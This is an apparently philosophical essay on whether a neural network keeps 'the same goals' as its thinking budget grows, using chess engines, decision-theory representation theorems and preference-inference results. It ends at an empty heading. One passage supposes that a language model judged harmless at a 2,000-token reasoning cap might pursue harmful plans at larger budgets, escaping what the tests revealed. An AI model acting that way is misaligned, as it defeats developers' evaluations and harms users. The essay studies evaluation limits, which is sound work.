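# Whether "the same goals with better reasoning" is well defined for neural networks

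## What it means to say that more thinking leaves an AI's goals unchanged

Many AI systems can use more or less computation before they act. A chess program can search further ahead, and a language model can write more reasoning before it answers. A system's thinking budget is the amount of computation it may use in this way while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Discussions of AI often assume the invariance claim, which is that a larger thinking budget leaves a system's goals the same and changes only how well the system pursues them.

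The claim that more thinking leaves an AI's goals unchanged fits a picture of agency that AI research inherited from decision theory. In this picture, an agent has beliefs and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Limits on computation affect how well the agent calculates expected utility but don't change the utility function. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly describes an agent as pursuing a goal under limited resources and continually deciding how much computation to use for its choices. Neural networks fit this picture less easily because training adjusts a very large number of weights together and usually produces no separate part that represents what the system wants.

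### A chess program with a stored goal

A simple chess program contains the rules of the game, a rule that scores finished games as won, drawn or lost, and an evaluation function that estimates the score of an unfinished position. Matthew Lai's *Giraffe* (2015) gives the standard search in a few lines of code. The search function tries each legal move, calls itself on the new position with the depth reduced by one, flips the sign of the result because the opponent moves next, and keeps the best score. When the depth reaches zero, it calls the evaluation function. The evaluation function takes only the position as input, so searches to depth 4 and depth 12 use the same function and, where a line ends in checkmate, the same rule for winning. Searching deeper therefore leaves this program's goals unchanged.

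Depth is the number of plies searched, where a ply is one turn by one player. Real engines search some lines further than others. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish, a leading engine, follows promising lines beyond the nominal depth and cuts unpromising ones short. Searching unevenly can cause mistakes, but it doesn't change the scoring rule.

The result of a search can change a great deal with depth. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, ran Stockfish on the 960 starting positions of a chess variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. At depth 10 the engine rated one of them +5.89 pawns in White's favour. At depth 15 the highest rating of any position was about +1.16, and at depth 30 it was +0.81. None of the top three positions at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20 or beyond. Barthelemy treats the large early figures as artefacts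 of shallow search, so the change is better described as an improvement in Stockfish's forecast than as a change in its goal.

That diagnosis depends on separating the program's forecasts from its values, which takes some care even in chess. The evaluation function is a built-in guess about how games from a given position will end, though it can look like a statement of what the program values. Strictly, the stored goal is the scoring of finished games. A search with unlimited time would follow every line to its end and never need the guess. A belief–value split divides a system into a part that represents how things are and a part that represents what is worth bringing about. The chess program has a privileged split, meaning that the facts about the program single out one split as correct, and anyone who can read the code can find it.

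### Networks without a separate store

*Orthogonality is expensive*, a blog post on AI design, calls systems like the chess program factored. A fully factored system has a model of the world, a planner that looks for good courses of action and a reward function that ranks their consequences, and an engineer can replace any of these without changing the others. Unfactored systems learn actions or values directly. A policy learned under one reward function may be very bad under another, because its weights already contain the results of planning for the old one. Engineers accept this loss of flexibility because planning afresh at every step takes a lot of computation. The post describes full separation as one end of a trade-off and places real systems, including humans, at various points along it.

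A policy network is a clear example of the unfactored kind. A policy is the rule that gives a system's action in each situation. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing itself, contains a network that assigns a probability to each move in a position. This network plays at grandmaster level without any search. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a position in which White's queen can give checkmate at once. The network gave that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. By suppressing features inside the network and measuring how the probabilities changed, they traced the checkmate's low probability to an excessive weight on defensive considerations around one pawn.

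The error looks like one of belief only if we assume that the network is aiming at mate, and that assumption comes from what people know about chess and about how Leela was trained. Lin and colleagues found features that respond to checkmate threats, but a feature that detects mate is not enough to show that the network has mate as a goal.

Language models raise the same difficulty in a less tidy form. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given all the text so far. When it reasons before answering, its own reasoning becomes part of that text. If *x* is the question, *r* the reasoning and *a* the answer, the probability of an answer under budget *b* is

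P_b(*a* | *x*) = Σ_r P_b(*r* | *x*) · P(*a* | *x*, *r*),

where the sum runs over the reasoning texts that fit within the budget. The same weights supply both factors. The reasoning may contain a statement of fact in one sentence and a judgement of importance in the next, and nothing in the formula marks which is which. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) shows that the boundary with chess engines is not sharp either. Its training data include 54.3 billion action values for chess, and its search procedure plays the move that the search has visited most often.

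An action value is a single number for how good it is to take a given action in a given situation. In the textbook case it is an expectation:

Q(*a*) = Σ_o p(*o* | *a*) · u(*o*),

the probability of each outcome multiplied by its worth, summed over outcomes. A network that learns Q learns the total and need not keep the factors. Suppose it assigns an action the value 5. The action may bring a certain reward of 5, or it may bring an even chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. Now let the network run for longer, and suppose the value rises to 8. On one account the outcome is still worth 10 and the estimated chance of it has gone from 50% to 80%. On another the chance is still 50% and the outcome is now worth 16. The first account describes better forecasting in the service of the same goal and the second describes a changed goal, yet both give exactly the same numbers and so the same choice.

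Real networks do merge the two in this way. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the win percentage that Stockfish assigned to each legal move, and had them play the move with the highest prediction. The networks could not see a game's history and so could not recognise a draw by repetition, so the team assigned 50% to any move that would cause one. A position with equal chances of winning and losing also gets 50%. A player who hates losing would prefer the certain draw, but both options have the same value.

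The training data also gave every forced mate the value 100%, however many moves it took. In one game, a network played a mate in five instead of a mate in three. When several winning moves tie for the highest value, such a network can switch between plans and sometimes fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the labels and to the absence of search and memory. Someone who saw only the games might suppose that the player liked having a winning position and cared little about finishing the game.

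### One policy for each budget

The invariance claim is easier to state for systems like these if we first describe their behaviour without mentioning goals. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, uses Agent(*l*, *M*) to denote the function that a program *l* implements when it runs on a machine *M*. This function takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns an action. It may well be different when the same program runs on a machine that allows more computation per move. If M_b is a machine that allows budget *b*, the system's policy at that budget is π_b = Agent(*l*, M_b). The system therefore has a family of policies, one for each thinking budget, and the invariance claim is that they all pursue the same goal, with greater success as *b* grows.

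People could know everything a system would do at every thinking budget and still disagree about its goal. Russell and Subramanian define performance with a utility function that belongs to the agent's designer, and they note that the agent itself need not represent that function.

It can also be hard in practice to decide what counts as the same system. In the tournament results that Ruoss and colleagues report, Leela's policy network alone had a rating of 2292, and Leela with 400 simulations of search had 2858. Part of this gain may come from added components rather than a larger search budget, because the search also uses the rules of the game and a second network that estimates values. Running the full engine with few simulations and then with many would isolate the budget's effect better.

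### Three readings of "the same goals"

To say that more thinking leaves an AI's goals unchanged can mean that its weights stay the same, that its choices stay the same, or that the goals one would correctly ascribe to it stay the same.

If an AI's "goals" are its weights, the claim that more thinking leaves them unchanged is true by definition but too weak to be interesting, because the weights stay fixed when only the thinking budget varies. A programmer could make a chess program score losses as wins and wins as losses at search depths above 10. The same code would then play to win at depth 4 and to lose at depth 12. A trained network could contain a similar switch, because the length of its reasoning so far can influence what it does next.

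Requiring an AI to make the same choices is too strict a test of whether its goals are unchanged. A forced mate in six takes eleven plies, so a chess engine can find it when searching to depth 12 but not to depth 4, and it may play different moves for that reason alone. If different moves meant different goals, no system could get better at pursuing the goals it already had. Subgoals can also change while the final goal stays the same. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) distinguishes final goals from subgoals and expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns. An engine may try to win a rook at one search depth and give a rook away at another, in both cases to win the game.

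The remaining reading is that the goals correctly ascribed to the AI stay the same, which is what people normally mean. This allows its choices to differ but still excludes the program that tries to lose. The difficulty is deciding which goals are correctly ascribed. For the chess program, one can read the code. For a network, one needs a standard of correctness, and philosophers disagree about what it should be. Interpretivists hold that to have a goal is to be best interpreted as having it. This is close to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which involves predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Realists about goals look for facts that do not depend on an interpreter. The obliqueness thesis, that thinking changes values as well as beliefs, also casts doubt on the claim that goals stay the same, since even a system with perfectly definite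 goals might not keep them as it thinks.

### False, underdetermined or indeterminate

The invariance claim can fail in more than one way, and the differences matter for what anyone could do about it.

It may simply be false. The program with the added line has a definite goal at each depth, and the goals are opposites.

Whether more thinking leaves an AI's goals unchanged may be underdetermined, meaning the available evidence does not settle the question even though there may be a correct answer. Someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2 bought a definite number of each, but you can't tell how many from the total. Similarly, if you can't read a chess program's code, its recorded games might be consistent both with an unchanged goal and with a change of goal that has not yet affected its moves. More games would help, and reading the code would settle the question.

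Or it may be indeterminate, meaning that no fact settles it. The distinction is best known from W. V. O. Quine's work on translation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit-part", and whenever one is in view, so is the other. Noam Chomsky objected that every science faces rival theories that fit its evidence, and that nobody infers from this that there is no fact about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation is worse off, because the rival translations would all still be available even if we had a complete theory of the physical world, with every fact in place.

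Quine's answer suggests a test for goals. Given all the facts about a network (its weights, its internal activity, its training history and its output for every input at every budget), are there two equally good belief–value splits, one on which its goals stay the same as the budget grows and one on which they change? If so, the invariance claim is indeterminate for that network and no further research will decide it. The example of the value that rises from 5 to 8 shows that a single number is not enough to decide between two such splits, but it does not show that all the facts together would also be insufficient.

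Quine's own argument does not automatically apply to neural networks, because he allowed as evidence only what speakers are disposed to say, whereas researchers can inspect a network's parts and intervene on them. The claim that more thinking leaves a network's goals unchanged could also be true even if the division between goals and reasoning is indeterminate. This would be the case if the acceptable divisions identified different goals but the goals stayed the same under each of them.

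### The orthogonality thesis and two uses of the claim

The invariance claim is easy to confuse with the better-known orthogonality thesis. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so a very intelligent agent and a much less intelligent one could each, in theory, have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, separates a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, for any tractable goal, an agent that pursues it is possible. In the strong form, such an agent also need not be twisted or inefficient, and building it involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal.

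Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the orthogonality thesis to describe which agents are possible, whereas the invariance claim concerns one actual system as its thinking budget changes. Yudkowsky says that the thesis does not hold for every architecture, and gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can be set up to care only about its own sensory data. On Bostrom's graph of intelligence against goals, the thesis says that some possible agent occupies nearly every point. It does not say that a given system keeps the same goals as it moves along the intelligence axis with more time to think. Bostrom even allows for powerful systems with nothing that clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires. The orthogonality thesis can still hold if such systems are possible, but it is much less clear what an unchanged goal would be in one of them.

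One of the two main uses of the invariance claim is to argue that a more capable system will pursue the same ends more effectively. Bostrom reasons this way when he says that, if designers succeed in giving an agent a stable goal, greater intelligence will make it more resourceful in pursuing that goal. He states this condition explicitly, and it is easy to understand for a factored design. If a system doesn't store its goal separately, someone has to explain what "stable" means before anyone can check whether the condition holds.

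The other purpose is to apply the results of safety tests at one thinking budget to another. Suppose a developer tests a language model with its reasoning capped at 2,000 tokens, finds no sign of harmful aims, and then lets customers run it with 50,000. If the extra tokens can add only competence, the model has the same goals in the longer runs, but it may still behave differently. Bostrom points out that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals, so a model might do nothing objectionable at 2,000 tokens only because it had not found a harmful plan that would serve them. To predict conduct at the larger budget from the tests, the developer would have to know what the goals were, and a test that records only what the model did does not necessarily reveal them.

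## The view that beliefs and values can be traded against each other

An agent chooses on the basis of its beliefs and values together, so an interpreter can often change the beliefs in an account of the agent, adjust the values to compensate, and still predict the same choices. Jessica Taylor, a critic of the orthogonality thesis, describes beliefs and values as "dual" for this reason. A developer trying to infer a model's goals from its behavior could therefore rule out some accounts by recording its choices in many more situations, but might never be left with just one. The problem arises even for the ideally rational agents of decision theory, so it does not depend on neural networks being untidy.

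The action value that rose from 5 to 8 was an example of this. An online essay, *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, gives a human example. Two billionaires, April and Autumn, switch their donations from a malaria charity to research on AI alignment. April now thinks the research is more likely to work. Autumn has accepted moral arguments about future generations and now thinks success would be worth more.

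We could probably tell April and Autumn apart by their other choices, since Autumn should now give up more for anything else that protects future generations and April has no reason to. Taylor's construction is more troubling because it preserves every choice in the decision problem.

### Doubling the odds and halving the stakes

Suppose an agent must choose an action *a* without knowing which world *w* it is in. The action and the world together produce an outcome *r*(*a*, *w*). The agent gives each world a probability P(*w*) and each outcome a utility U, and it picks the action with the highest value of

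Σ_w P(*w*) · U(*r*(*a*, *w*)).

We can take any set of worlds, such as those in which it rains tomorrow, double the weight of each, and divide all the weights by a constant *Z* so that they sum to 1 again. We then halve the utility of everything that happens in the rainy worlds. The doubling and halving cancel, so each action's new expected utility is the old one divided by *Z*. Since *Z* is the same for every action, the agent ranks its actions as before.

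An interpreter can multiply the weight of each world by any positive number, not only two, and divide the utilities in that world by the same number. If nothing restricts the utilities, the agent's choices therefore fit any assignment of probabilities that gives zero to the same worlds as the original.

Taylor presents the new utility as a function of the outcome alone, but her formula for it also depends on the world. If the agent can win $10 whether or not it rains, the formula assigns two different utilities to the same $10. One fix is to let utility depend on the world as well as the outcome, which decision theorists call state-dependent utility. Another is to describe outcomes more finely, so that winning $10 in the rain and winning $10 in dry weather are different outcomes. The arithmetic works with either fix, but someone who thinks there is a single correct split between beliefs and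 values can object to both.

### Learning compared with correcting a mistake

The following example, with invented numbers, shows when this freedom matters for the invariance claim. Act *a* has value 3 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Act *b* has value 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. A fair coin flip determined which state holds.

On the face-value account, the agent gives each state a probability of 1/2 and values payoffs at their stated amounts. The discounted account applies Taylor's recipe to state 1, so the agent gives state 1 a probability of 2/3 and state 2 a probability of 1/3, and values payoffs in state 1 at half their stated amounts. The agent chooses *a* on both accounts.

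| Situation | Face-value account: *a* | Face-value account: *b* | Discounted account: *a* | Discounted account: *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| After evidence twice as likely in state 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1 |
| After setting both probabilities to 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Suppose the agent sees evidence that is twice as likely in state 2 as in state 1. On the face-value account its probabilities move from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3. On the discounted account they move from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/2 and 1/2. Both accounts now predict *b*. They will agree after any other evidence too, because updating multiplies each state's weight by the same factor on both accounts, namely the probability of the evidence in that state.

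A commenter on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* argues that people who alter their probabilities will respond wrongly to new evidence. A founder whose start-up has a 10% chance of making $9 billion might find it more comforting to think of it as having a 90% chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is $0.9 billion in both cases. If the founder then gets evidence that is twice as likely when the start-up will succeed, the 10% rises to 18%, but the 90% rises only to 95%. The expected profit becomes $1.64 billion on the accurate figures and $0.95 billion on the comforting ones. The two could match only if the comforting probability rose to 164%, which is impossible.

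The trouble comes from adjusting only the value of success. Suppose the founder can sell the idea for a guaranteed $1 billion. Under Taylor's recipe, the $1 billion must count a ninth as much in the worlds where the start-up would succeed and nine times as much in those where it would fail. Before the evidence arrives, selling is worth 1 and the start-up 0.9 on both sets of figures. Afterwards, the start-up is worth 1.64 and selling 1 on the honest figures, while on the comforting figures the start-up is worth 0.95 and selling 0.58. The ratio is the same, so the founder keeps the start-up either way.

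Correcting a mistake has a different effect. Suppose the agent in the two-state example gets no evidence but reasons more carefully about a fair coin, and so gives each state a probability of 1/2. Its utilities stay the same. On the face-value account, it already had the right probabilities and keeps choosing *a*, but on the discounted account, it had overestimated the probability of state 1 and switches to *b*.

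Whether the invariance claim holds therefore depends on the account. Imagine a system that chooses *a* on a small thinking budget and *b* on a large one, with the same evidence throughout. On the discounted account, it kept its goals and corrected a false belief. On the face-value account, it started with the right beliefs, so either its beliefs got worse or its goals changed. If the system had still chosen *a* on the large budget, it would have kept its goals and reasoned well on the face-value account, but not on the discounted one.

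The same essay gives a human example with this structure. Bart buys bonds instead of stocks. He may do so because the money is for his retirement and losing it would hurt him badly, or because he grew up during a financial crash and overestimates the risk of a loss. Careful thought about the historical record should move Bart to buy stocks if he overestimates the risk, but not if he can't afford to lose the money.

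It is an open question which of these two processes a larger thinking budget resembles. A chess program that searches deeper and finds a forced mate has learned something, and one can treat the result as evidence. As long as thinking works this way, equivalent accounts remain equivalent and the choice between them does no harm. Taylor, who argues more broadly that thinking changes values as well as beliefs, doubts that all reasoning under limited computation can work this way. A system might also use extra reasoning to fix a bad starting assumption, as Bart would if he stopped relying on his childhood. This looks more like correction, which is often roughly what people mean by "better reasoning".

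The duality shows that an agent's choices don't determine the split between its beliefs and values, but not that there is no fact about what the agent believes. For example, professional traders often price financial products as if losses were more likely than they believe, because it simplifies the mathematics. Someone who saw only the prices might mistake these probabilities for the traders' real beliefs, but the traders know the difference.

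### Savage's theorem and the choice of currency

Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seems to rule out the discounted account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Savage starts with a set of states and a set of outcomes, and treats an act as any function that assigns an outcome to each state. He showed that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, there is a unique probability function and a utility function on outcomes such that the agent maximises expected utility. One of the axioms, State Neutrality, requires that learning the state does not change how the agent ranks outcomes. The discounted account gives the same payoff a different worth in each state, which seems to violate this axiom.

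State Neutrality does not rule out the discounted account, because it concerns only the order of outcomes, and on that account a payoff of 3 is better than a payoff of 2 in both states. Savage's other axioms cannot rule it out either, because they restrict only an agent's preferences, and the two accounts describe the same preferences among acts. Savage's theorem yields a unique probability only because it requires a utility function that gives each outcome the same value in every state. The interpreter imposes that requirement on the description, and the agent's preferences do not guarantee that the resulting description is right.

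Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the point with an example about money in two currencies. Their idea applies to the two-state example if the payoffs are in dollars and a dollar buys 100 yen in state 1 and 200 yen in state 2. Act *a* then pays $3, or 300 yen, in state 1, and act *b* pays $2, or 400 yen, in state 2. The agent is indifferent between receiving a dollar in state 1 and a dollar in state 2.

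An economist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both states will conclude that the agent gives each state a probability of 1/2. An economist who instead assumes that a yen is worth the same in both states will conclude that the agent thinks state 1 is twice as likely as state 2, because the agent is indifferent between 100 yen in state 1 and 200 yen in state 2. The first economist reaches the face-value account and the second reaches the discounted one. In each account, utility is independent of the state when money is measured in one currency and depends on the state when it is measured in the other. Savage's axioms hold for both accounts.

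People may care about what money buys rather than about dollars or yen, and if we knew which goods the agent ultimately cared about, we could use them to fix the scale. But then we would need to know a good deal about the agent's values before we could work out its beliefs, and the method was supposed to work out both.

The other repair, describing outcomes in more detail, leads to a different problem. Suppose someone is deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend, and lemonade is better on hot days. To respect State Neutrality, the outcomes must include the weather, as in "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theory requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, so the person must have preferences about an act that produces "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension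 within the theory, since it is hard to see why a rational agent should have preferences about such acts.

If outcomes record the state, only an impossible act of this kind could distinguish the two accounts in the two-state example, and nobody could offer such an act to a person or a neural network. One such act would deliver "3 received in state 1" when state 2 holds, and nothing otherwise. It is worth 1.5 on the face-value account, which is more than *b* at 1, but 0.5 on the discounted account, which is less than *b* at 0.67.

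### Probability and desirability as two coordinates

Richard Jeffrey developed a theory of expected utility without impossible acts, and Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Broome (1990) explains it clearly in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. Beliefs and desires both apply to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. The swim is less desirable if I am likely to get cramp, and cramp is worse if I am likely to drown. In Bolker's version, every proposition divides further in this way, so no bottom level of outcomes has a worth independent of belief. Broome thinks complete possible worlds might be plausible candidates for such a level in another version.

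*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* favours this approach for agents that are part of the world they reason about. The theory should let such an agent hold beliefs about its own actions and should not require it to rank things it considers impossible.

Jeffrey's theory still leaves some freedom to trade beliefs against values. Scott Garrabrant found a geometric way to see this, which Abram Demski has set out. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin, with its probability P as the horizontal coordinate and Q = P × V as the vertical coordinate, where V is its desirability. If two propositions cannot both be true, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. An arrow's slope, Q/P, is the proposition's desirability, so the agent prefers propositions whose arrows have higher slopes. As long as all the arrows still point to the right of the vertical axis, rotating them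 by the same angle changes their coordinates but keeps the order of their slopes, so the agent's preferences stay the same.

In Demski's example, a traveller can take a left path or a right path and may be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. At first the traveller considers all four combinations equally likely. A rotation of 30 degrees, with the probabilities then rescaled to sum to 1, gives these figures:

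| Combination | Probability before | Desirability before | Probability after | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path in Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Before the rotation, going left has a desirability of 0.25 and going right −0.25. Afterwards, the desirabilities are 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But the traveller now oddly treats the choice of path as evidence about the world, giving Left World a probability of about 25% if they go left and 69% if they go right. Larger stakes in Left World compensate for these changed probabilities.

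One could dismiss the rotated account because nothing in the story links the path to the world. A traveller who believed in such a link would be strange, but a preference ranking alone does not rule out strange beliefs. Ruling them out requires a view about which beliefs the traveller has or ought to have.

Bolker worked out exactly how much freedom there is. Broome simplifies the result by setting the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true at zero. Two accounts then represent the same preferences if and only if

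P′(*A*) = P(*A*) · (1 + *c*V(*A*)) and V′(*A*) = *k*V(*A*) / (1 + *c*V(*A*))

for every proposition *A*, where *k* is positive and 1 + *c*V(*A*) is always above zero. The constant *k* only changes the unit of desirability. The constant *c* does the trading. If *c* is positive, good propositions become more probable and bad ones less so, and the desirabilities change to compensate. In the traveller's case *c* is about −0.58, so the golden city lost probability and the bandits gained it.

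Broome also shows that the probabilities are unique when desirability has no upper or lower limit. A negative *c* would make 1 + *c*V(*A*) negative for sufficiently desirable propositions, and a positive *c* would do the same for sufficiently undesirable ones, so *c* must be zero and no trade is possible. Broome admits that it is unclear what is special about preferences of this kind. They must have no best and no worst proposition, but that is not sufficient. The chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained predict win percentages between 0 and 100, so anyone who read those numbers as desirabilities could not use this result to show that the probabilities are unique.

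Jeffrey's theory permits far fewer trades than Taylor's recipe because it uses the agent's preferences between pieces of news as well as between acts. In the two-state example, the agent could learn that it has chosen *a* and state 1 holds, or that it has chosen *b* and state 2 holds. The first piece of news is worth 3 and the second 2 on the face-value account, while on the discounted account they are worth 1.5 and 2. The accounts therefore disagree about which news is better, even though they agree about which act to choose. A person can say which news they would welcome more, but it is much less clear what would count as such a preference in a network that only selects chess moves. Bolker's theorem also assumes preferences between any two propositions, however finely they divide.

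### Adding a ranking of confidence

Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, removes the remaining freedom by starting with two rankings of propositions, one by how much the agent wants them to be true and the other by how likely the agent thinks they are. Joyce thinks it "wrong-headed" to derive the laws of rational belief from those of rational desire, partly because doing so requires excessively strong conditions on preferences.

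Broome describes a test that shows how preferences can reveal comparative probability. Suppose an agent finds two incompatible propositions, *A* and *B*, equally desirable, and finds a third, *C*, which is incompatible with both, more desirable. If the agent thinks *A* is likelier than *B*, then "*A* or *C*" will be less attractive than "*B* or *C*", because each option's desirability is an average weighted by probability, and *A* gets more weight in the first than *B* does in the second. Joyce's Coherence axiom requires the agent's confidence ranking to agree with their preference ranking on tests of this general kind. Together with his other axioms, it yields a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit.

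A little information about confidence can be enough to single out one account. In the traveller's case, it is enough to know that the traveller considers the golden city and the bandits equally likely, because any value of *c* other than zero would make one likelier than the other. In the two-state example, only the face-value account fits a judgement that the states are equally likely. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* reports a related theorem, in which a preference ranking and a confidence ranking together imply a unique probability function that represents the confidence ranking.

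These theorems take the confidence ranking as given. Elliott (2024), in *Measurement of Subjective Probability*, distinguishes between methods that start from comparative confidence and methods that rely on how beliefs and desires jointly produce choices. Applying the first kind of method to a neural network requires something that serves as confidence and is not just another of the network's choices.

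We can ask a language model which of two events is more likely, but its answer is also an output of its policy, and training may have rewarded answers that sound cautious or confident. An interpreter who prefers the discounted account can say that the model gives state 1 a probability of 2/3 but has some motive for answering "equally likely". This explanation becomes less plausible if the model gives the same answer under many different incentives, but that judgment relies partly on a preference for simpler explanations.

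A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, not to states of the world. If the model was trained only to predict text, these probabilities may still be a fair guide to what it has learned about the world. Once developers have trained it further with rewards, they also reflect which answers earned a reward. The move probabilities of Leela's policy network are even less suitable as a measure of belief. The network gave 28.8% to an immediate checkmate, but this was its tendency to play the move and doesn't necessarily mean it had 28.8% confidence in anything.

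Researchers could also look inside the network for a quantity that rises with evidence for state 1, stays the same when only the payoffs change, and affects choices as a probability would. Finding one would not be enough to separate the two accounts. The odds of state 1 on the discounted account are always twice those on the face-value account, so both rise and fall together. To tell which odds the quantity represents, researchers would need to find the network using it for another purpose, such as predicting which state holds in a task that rewards only accuracy. A prediction of 50% would favour the face-value account, if the quantity has the same meaning in both uses.

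A last option is to assume that the network's confidence matches the real frequencies of events. In the two-state example, the coin is fair, so this assumption would select the face-value account. But it presupposes that the network already reasons well, and the invariance claim is about systems that may reason badly on a small budget. Without the assumption, an interpreter has to infer the network's goals and the quality of its reasoning together, which allows many more combinations than trading probability against utility does.

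If a network did have a confidence ranking at each thinking budget, and its preferences met Joyce's other conditions, the invariance claim would have a precise meaning, namely that the utility functions recovered at different budgets are the same except for their zero point and unit. The confidence rankings could still differ between budgets, since better reasoning should change what the system believes.

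## The view that any goal fits, given a suitable account of the reasoning

When a system does something that seems not to serve a goal, an interpreter can either stop attributing that goal to it or say that it has the goal but reasoned badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that if nothing limits what counts as bad reasoning, every goal fits every pattern of behaviour. The paper is about how a machine might infer human preferences, but the argument applies to anything with a policy.

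In their framework, a reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing.

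For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever reward function it receives. A chess engine that wins nearly all its games is therefore compatible with the goal of losing, or of moving its knights as often as possible, given a suitable planner.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has long dealt with milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward leaves the same actions best, but this is harmless because the agent's preferences keep the same order. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes other ambiguities, but this doesn't work for an agent of unknown rationality, which may reason badly in all of them.

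### Three pairs that simplicity does not exclude

Most of the planners that link a policy to an arbitrary reward look contrived, so it is natural to prefer simple pairs. The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann is that this preference does not help. They build three pairs directly from the policy:

| Pair | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs the policy, whatever the reward | 0 for every action |
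| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other |
| Negated greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A program for a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, applying the planner to the reward, to produce the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines, so all three are close to the simplest pair possible. The number of extra lines depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which any chosen pair has a one-character program. They assume a reasonable language, in which operations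 such as taking a maximum or flipping a sign are short.

Counting running time as well does not necessarily rule out the indifferent or the greedy planner. The indifferent planner runs the policy only once. The greedy planner seems wasteful because it has to check each action against the reward to find the best one, and each check runs the policy again. But it can avoid these repeated runs if it receives the reward as source code and has a special rule for rewards of this form. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the three pairs in the table but allows mixtures, such as a pair that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

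Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible pair of planner and reward function from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then runs p. For any reward function R, the pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R) because the two sign changes cancel, and its program is only slightly longer. For example, a strong chess engine's moves are consistent both with a goal of winning and good planning, and with a goal of losing and planning that reliably picks moves that win.

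### Improving the planner while the reward stays fixed

In this notation, the invariance claim requires one reward function R and a planner p_b for each thinking budget b, such that π_b = p_b(R) and the planners improve as b grows. A natural measure of a planner's quality is its regret, the gap between the most reward any policy could earn and what the planner's policy earns.

Under the greedy pair, the system already earns the maximum reward in every situation, so it has no regret to reduce. If it acts differently when given more computation, an interpreter who keeps the planner greedy has to write a new reward for the new policy, and so must count every change in behaviour as a change of goal.

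The indifferent pair leads to the opposite conclusion. Every policy earns zero reward, so the system trivially keeps the same goals however its behaviour changes, but no change improves its reasoning.

Under the negated greedy pair, regret is as high as it can be, and a better planner would avoid whatever the system currently does in every situation. If only two actions are available, the improved system would always take the other one. Negating a sensible pair has a similar effect. Suppose a chess engine wins most of its games at depth 4. Every move it has made at that depth fits both a fairly good planner with the goal of winning and a fairly bad planner with the goal of losing. Better planning would bring more wins under the first description and losses under the second.

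Someone who can read the code of the chess program that swaps the scores for wins and losses above depth 10 will say that its goal changes, but someone who sees only its moves can say that it wants to win at every depth and that its planner picks the worst moves for winning above depth 10. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related case, in which a machine manipulates a person into acting differently. We can say that the person is still rational and now pursues a different reward, or that their reward is the same and the manipulation has stopped them acting on it. Most of us would choose the second account for someone under coercion, but the behaviour is compatible with both.

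### Why a second budget does not settle the matter

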